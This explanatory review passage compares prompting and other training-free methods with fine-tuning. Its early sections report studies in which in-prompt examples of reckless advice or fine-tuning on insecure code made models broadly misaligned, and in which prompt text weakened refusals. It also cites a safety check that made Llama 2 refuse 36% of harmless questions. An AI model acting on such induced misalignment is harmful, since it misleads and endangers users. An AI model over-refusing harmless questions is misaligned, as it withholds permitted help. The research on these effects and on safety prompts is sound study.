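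Stopping training early is another remedy. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early prevented statistically clear misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Under hostile prompts, however, the early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one, though the early-stopped DeepSeek model was less affected.

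### The same kind of examples in a prompt

Narrow examples can cause broad misalignment in a frozen model too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice, then asked 64 other questions. Across ten sets of examples per subject, 30.6% of its answers were misaligned after financial advice and 32.3% after advice on extreme sports. The rates were almost as high on questions unrelated to money or danger. For example, when a user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

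The next table shows how the rate changed with the number of examples. The false claims were not dangerous, and the percentages exclude incoherent answers.

| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False claims | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

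Adding more examples of bad advice to the prompt didn't make the model worse, partly because it refused more often as the prompt grew. But these figures come from a single collection of examples, so the decline may reflect which examples the researchers added.

How the prompt presented the harmful answers mattered more than how many it included. When it presented them as documents to consult rather than behaviour to continue, fewer than 1% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. This is reassuring for retrieval. In a separate test where the prompt treated retrieved documents as evidence, 26% of the documents retrieved for financial questions were harmful, but only 1.0% of the answers were unsafe. For sports questions, 46% of the documents were harmful and 2.6% of the answers were unsafe.

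Models also differed greatly. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but each test had only 32 answers. A model that gives misaligned answers 9% of the time would give none in such a test about one time in twenty. Open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion weights showed no consistent effect.

### Comparing weights and context fairly

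Gemini's 31% after eight examples is hard to compare with GPT-4o's 6% or 20% after 6,000, because the models, questions, judges and examples were all different. Wrong advice also tends to cause more misalignment than insecure code, so it is fairer to compare studies that used similar material.

| Material | Examples in fine-tuning | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o: 20% on selected questions, 6% on pre-registered ones | No effect in an earlier study |
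| Bad advice | OLMo 3 (7 billion weights): over 40% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 31–32%; Grok 4.1: 11%; several other models: 0% |

Schreiber and Goldstein report that the earlier study in the table, by Afonin and colleagues (2025), found rates of 2% to 17% with medical and security examples in the prompt, but zero with insecure code. Li and colleagues made Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them, but Liu and colleagues saw no misaligned answers from the same models when the prompt contained eight examples of financial advice.

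Fine-tuning therefore seems to affect more models, but the fine-tuning experiments also used far more examples. A fair test would give the same model the same examples, once through fine-tuning and once in the prompt, then use the same questions and judge for both. Some of the test questions would also need to resemble the examples, since a fine-tuned model can pass standard tests and still be misaligned.

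The practical differences are clearer than the rates. A person can read a prompt to look for bad examples, and deleting them ends their effect. An effect in the weights is present in every conversation, and nobody can find it by reading the weights. Prompting loses some of this advantage if software adds the same text to every request, as it might with a library of stored lessons, because any harm then lasts until someone notices and removes the text.

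Text in a prompt can also weaken refusals directly. Tang and colleagues saw this when they added answers to the prompts of frozen models, taken from versions altered to stop refusing. Leaving the weights alone preserves the safety training but doesn't ensure that the model acts on it.

### Safety measures that need no training

Training-free alignment uses inference-time methods to make a model behave more safely. The simplest is a safety prompt, such as a reminder to answer responsibly or to put safety before helpfulness. Liu and colleagues used a system message (instructions from the developer that take priority over the user's) to tell Gemini to treat the harmful examples as untrusted evidence. In each of four tests, misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none out of 105. The model could still find and use information in the untrusted text. The researchers tested only fixed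 prompts, so the results don't show that the message would withstand someone who kept adapting their approach.

Fixing the first words of a reply can also restore safety lost in fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 models that had received extra safety training but became much less safe after ordinary fine-tuning. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on 256. Starting every reply this way would spoil ordinary answers, so a working system would also have to detect harmful requests.

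Other methods guide the model as it writes. CoCA, by Pan and colleagues, compares the model's logits with and without a safety prompt and amplifies the difference. In RAIN, the model evaluates its own partial answer and goes back if it finds a problem. Steering can also make models more honest, as it did with the Llama model given malicious instructions. Developers can also check or rewrite a finished answer, even when they can't see the model's probabilities. There are fewer recent measurements of guided decoding and correction than of prompts. These methods can make a model less helpful, as the safety check did when it made Llama 2 refuse 36% of harmless questions.

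All these measures depend on whoever runs the model. A company that hosts a model can apply a safety prompt or check to every request, and users can't simply delete it. But someone who downloads the model can run it without the prompt, steering or check, leaving only whatever safety the weights provide. Further fine-tuning can weaken the safety training in the weights, but removing it takes more than leaving out an instruction. Training-free measures are therefore most useful as an extra layer on a model that already has safety training, especially when one organisation controls how the model runs.

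## What can a frozen model not do, and what does leaving it frozen cost?

A frozen model probably can't learn a skill from its prompt if pretraining didn't teach it the parts of that skill. It can also cost more to run than a smaller fine-tuned model, because every request repeats the extra text or computation. In one comparison, fine-tuning cost far more at first but became cheaper after about 665,000 problems. A developer with a useful prompt can train the model to behave as if the prompt were always there, and this seems to cause less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

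The evidence about skills comes mainly from mathematical proofs and very small models, so it is less certain for large ones.

### Can examples in a prompt do the work of fine-tuning?

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (Sharma, 2025) argues that, in theory, a base model with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt can approximate the model that supervised fine-tuning would have produced. The difference between the two models' probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The argument assumes unlimited context and computing power, a model that can simulate any computation, and access to the fine-tuning data.

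To match the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities in m different contexts, with a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of examples needed is roughly:

(m × V / ε²) × ln(m/δ)

Here ε is the error allowed and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For 100 contexts, a vocabulary of 50,000, an allowed error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of exceeding it, this comes to about 4.6 billion examples. GPT-4.1, which Sharma cites for its long context, could take a million tokens of input.

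Simple classification needs far fewer examples. About 460 are enough for the same error and chance of failure if software picks examples similar to each question. Sharma gives a similarly small requirement for longer text, but it is hard to reconcile with the first formula. For a one-token answer in one context, this requirement comes to about 5,000 examples, while the first formula gives 23 million.

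A bigger gap is that the proof assumes the model learns well from its prompt. It includes an error term for imperfect in-context learning but treats it as small, although the size of that error is the main question. The result therefore shows that enough examples contain the necessary information, but not that a particular model can use it.

### Why a prompt may not teach a new skill

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) identified a structural limit on what a frozen model can learn through prefix-tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input at every layer. The limit also applies to written prompts and soft prompts, because they are special cases of prefix-tuning.

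Suppose that, when processing "tomato", an attention head gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "bowl" and 10% to "the". A prefix can take some of that attention for itself. If it takes half, the other three get 30%, 15% and 5%, so "salad" still gets twice as much as "bowl". If a is the share that the prefix takes, the head's new output is:

a × (information from the prefix) + (1 − a) × (original output)

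A prefix can shift an attention head's output, but it can't change which parts of the input the head attends to. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine attention.

Petrov and colleagues tested this with tiny models. One learned to sort digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%. The model had learned to look for the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

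Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. Another model was trained on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. When nothing indicated which task to do, it got each right about a quarter of the time. A single-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

A larger model with the same training could also combine two skills. With a prefix, it sorted digits and then added one to each with 93% accuracy, although it had not been trained on that task. But it scored 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit appeared, which it had not learned from any of the four training tasks. On this counting task, a smaller model scored 92% with a LoRA adapter and 0% with a prefix that had the same number of adjustable values.

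The limit is strict only within a single layer. By changing the first layer's output, a prefix can alter what later layers attend to, though less flexibly than fine-tuning can. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, which learn a much wider range of skills in pretraining. They predicted that a model would probably fail to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated examples in its prompt. That may be too pessimistic, since the models Ghosh and colleagues tested learned something about invented grammars from their prompts.

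*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also questions whether fixed attention explains why prefix-tuning often performs poorly. It attributes the problem to a trade-off in the formula above. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes so much attention that the input has too little influence, while a relatively short prefix has little effect.

### Can the right prompt make a model compute anything?

Other proofs seem to contradict this limit. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix can make even a single attention head approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one transformer of finite size can compute anything computable, given a suitable prompt.

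The results are compatible because these proofs show that a model with specially chosen weights exists that has a prompt for every function. The earlier result is about a model whose weights are already fixed, where some tasks may have no prompt that works. In the specially built models, the prefix can act as a table of answers from which the model looks up the right one, so its attention never needs to change. Nobody has shown that ordinary pretraining produces weights like these.

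Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a soft prompt can make a one-layer attention network approximate any sufficiently smooth function, even if the network's weights are random rather than specially chosen. The network then works like a classical statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging nearby known values. The prompt must still supply everything specific to the function, and greater accuracy can require a longer prompt, larger vectors or a wider network. The theorem also applies to mathematical functions, which are much simpler than most language tasks.

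Even if a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu, Liu and colleagues proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This doesn't rule out programs such as GEPA, which only need to find a better prompt than the one they started with.

They also showed that short prompts can't produce every long answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 50,000¹⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Most of those answers are gibberish, so this limit matters less in practice than it might seem.

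Another of their results is about how many examples a developer needs for a prompt's score to be a reliable guide to its performance on new questions. For a prompt of L tokens tested on N examples, the gap between the two is, with high probability, at most about:

√(8 × L × ln V / N)

Under the formula, keeping the gap below 10 percentage points for a 100-token prompt would take about 870,000 examples. The formula covers every possible model and task, including models built to memorise their examples, so it is far too conservative for ordinary use. Lumer and colleagues' much longer prompts improved results on new topics after validation on only 24 questions.

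### A task that a prompt can't describe

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bayesian account of in-context learning to work out when prompting should fail. If a prompt only helps a model recognise a task from pretraining, it should fail when the task is truly new, and it may fail when the task is a mixture of familiar ones.

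To test this, they trained small models to predict coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every possible bias equally likely. They then tried to prompt the models to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors achieved the best possible performance, but no sequence of six actual flips did. After h heads in six flips, an ideal model would predict heads with probability (h + 1)/8, which is 12.5% for no heads and 25% for one, so no sequence gives 20%.

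The harder target was a coin picked at random from two equally likely ones, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. None of the prompts or prefixes tested reached the best possible performance, even with 25 vectors. Fine-tuning all the weights did, and so did LoRA in the transformer.

The reason is that a list of flips can point to only one bias. If the prompt contains three heads and three tails, the model concludes that the coin is roughly fair. When the next flip is heads, it predicts another head with probability (4 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 56%. A model that knew about the two coins would realise that it probably had the second one, and would predict:

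0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%

These models could take only heads and tails as input. A language model can also be given a sentence explaining that there are two coins, so it may avoid this failure. Genewein and colleagues also note that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a large model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its pretraining covered.

### When does fine-tuning become cheaper?

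The best cost figures come from *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which compares a library of lessons for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with ReTool, the 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL on maths. Writing the lessons took six hours and cost about $18. Reproducing ReTool's training took about 20,000 GPU hours at $0.50 an hour, or $10,000.

After that, the fine-tuned model was cheaper to use. DeepSeek read an average of 60,000 tokens and wrote 8,000 for each problem, at a cost of about $0.02. ReTool ran on four GPUs, which together cost $2 an hour and could solve about 400 problems in that time, or $0.005 each. The total costs are equal after n problems, where:

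18 + 0.02n = 10,000 + 0.005n

n = 9,982 / 0.015 ≈ 665,000

This calculation assumes that the GPUs are always busy. A developer who rents them continuously pays the same $2 an hour no matter how many problems arrive, so the break-even point depends on demand.

| Problems per hour | Fine-tuned model's cost per problem | Problems needed to break even | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $0.005 | 665,000 | 69 days |
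| 200 | $0.010 | 998,000 | 208 days |
| 125 | $0.016 | 2.5 million | 2.3 years |
| 100 or fewer | $0.020 or more | Never | Never |

At low demand, the frozen model is cheaper because the developer pays only for the tokens used. Even at 125 problems an hour, the fine-tuned model would probably be out of date before its savings covered its cost.

The two models being compared are also very different. DeepSeek has about 20 times as many weights as ReTool and solved 82.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with ReTool's 67.0%. Counting only correct answers lowers the break-even point slightly, to about 600,000, but the difference in accuracy matters more if mistakes are expensive. Lessons for a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model cost only $4, but even with them the model was only half as accurate as ReTool.

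The $0.02 figure also depends on a discount for cached text, which the provider has already processed and can reuse. DeepSeek solved each problem in several steps, and the input to each step included its earlier work, so most of the input qualified for the lower price. All these figures date from October 2025, and a change in the price of tokens or GPUs would move the break-even point.

### Other running costs

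Instructions and examples in a prompt take up space that the model also needs for the question and answer. In a model with a 4,096-token limit, ten examples of 400 tokens each would leave only 96 tokens for both. Newer models can read far more, but the developer still pays for the extra tokens.

A longer prompt doesn't always make a model noticeably slower. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that longer prefixes had a negligible effect on speed, because a GPU can process the whole prefix at once. But its prefixes were only about 200 vectors long, so the result may not hold for prompts with tens of thousands of tokens. Methods that generate more text add computation more directly. In one test, power sampling used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

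Very long prompts can also make a model less responsive to the question. Yu and colleagues proved that if a prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model will respond almost identically to any two questions that have the same length and last token. To see why, suppose an attention head gives each token of a 20-token question 1,000 times as much weight as each token of the prompt. With a 20,000-token prompt, the question gets half of the head's attention. With 2 million tokens, it gets 1%. The proof doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem in a real model, and a model that gives the question more weight could handle a longer prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found that longer prompts confused Gemini 1.5 Flash, but that is an older model and their material was unusual.

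Some methods also need access that a commercial provider may not offer. The next table compares the main methods.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt or stored lessons | Text only | Reading a longer prompt |
| Soft prompt | Ability to supply vectors as input | Reading a slightly longer input |
| Steering vector | Activations | Very little |
| Logit bias | A setting for adjusting chosen tokens | Very little |
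| Proxy tuning | Logits for every token | Running two smaller models |
| Power sampling | Probabilities of generated tokens | Generating many times more text |
| Best-of-N | Finished answers | Writing N answers and scoring them |
| SFT-as-context | Finished answers | Running a second model |

Fine-tuning also requires access, either to the weights or to a provider's fine-tuning service. A developer who has neither may only be able to prompt the model or choose among its finished answers.

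### Moving a behaviour from the prompt into the weights

If every request uses the same long prompt, a developer may want to keep the behaviour it produces without sending it each time. Context distillation does this by using one model as both a teacher, which sees the prompt, and a student, which doesn't. Training changes the student's weights until it answers as the teacher would. Mazzawi and colleagues have the same aim, but they calculate the weight changes directly instead of training the model.

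In early versions, the teacher wrote the answers and the student learned to imitate them. The self-distillation method that Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2026 has two main differences. The student writes the answers itself, so it learns to correct its own mistakes. The teacher also sees a different example for each question, instead of one fixed prompt. For each token the student writes, training in effect uses this score:

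ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the teacher's prompt contains an example in formal French. If the student assigns "Salut" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher assigns it 0.06, the score is ln(0.06/0.60), or −2.3, so training makes "Salut" less likely. If the student assigns "Bonjour" 0.20 and the teacher assigns it 0.80, the score is ln(0.80/0.20), or +1.4, so training makes "Bonjour" more likely.

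Shenfeld and colleagues show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. It should work well if the teacher is accurate and close to the original model, so they checked both conditions on a task of choosing the right software command. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems on its own and 100% with an example in its prompt. Each example was a response to the same question the model was answering, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, but the reasoning was sound in all 50 answers that the researchers read.

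The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the same examples with SFT. If forgetting increases with KL divergence, a student that imitates this teacher should forget less than the SFT model.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, researchers trained one model on three tasks in turn: science questions, software commands and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model learned each new task while keeping its performance on the earlier ones, whereas with SFT its performance on each task fell once training on the next began. The paper presents self-distillation as a practical way for models to keep learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) is more cautious, writing that these methods "have claimed" near-seamless learning without forgetting.

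Having the student write the answers seems important. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the teacher receives feedback such as error messages from code. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers led to lower scores on the new coding task and more forgetting than training on the student's own attempts.

Wang and colleagues found that this method, SDPO, could cause more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapse. Their result doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues', whose teacher is given an example of a good answer to aim for, while SDPO's is given an error message that only indicates what went wrong. Wang and colleagues' result does show that self-distillation isn't safe in every form, so a developer still needs to test the model's older abilities after training.

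If the teacher fails even with a good example in its prompt, the student has nothing useful to copy, and the developer needs RL or better training data instead.
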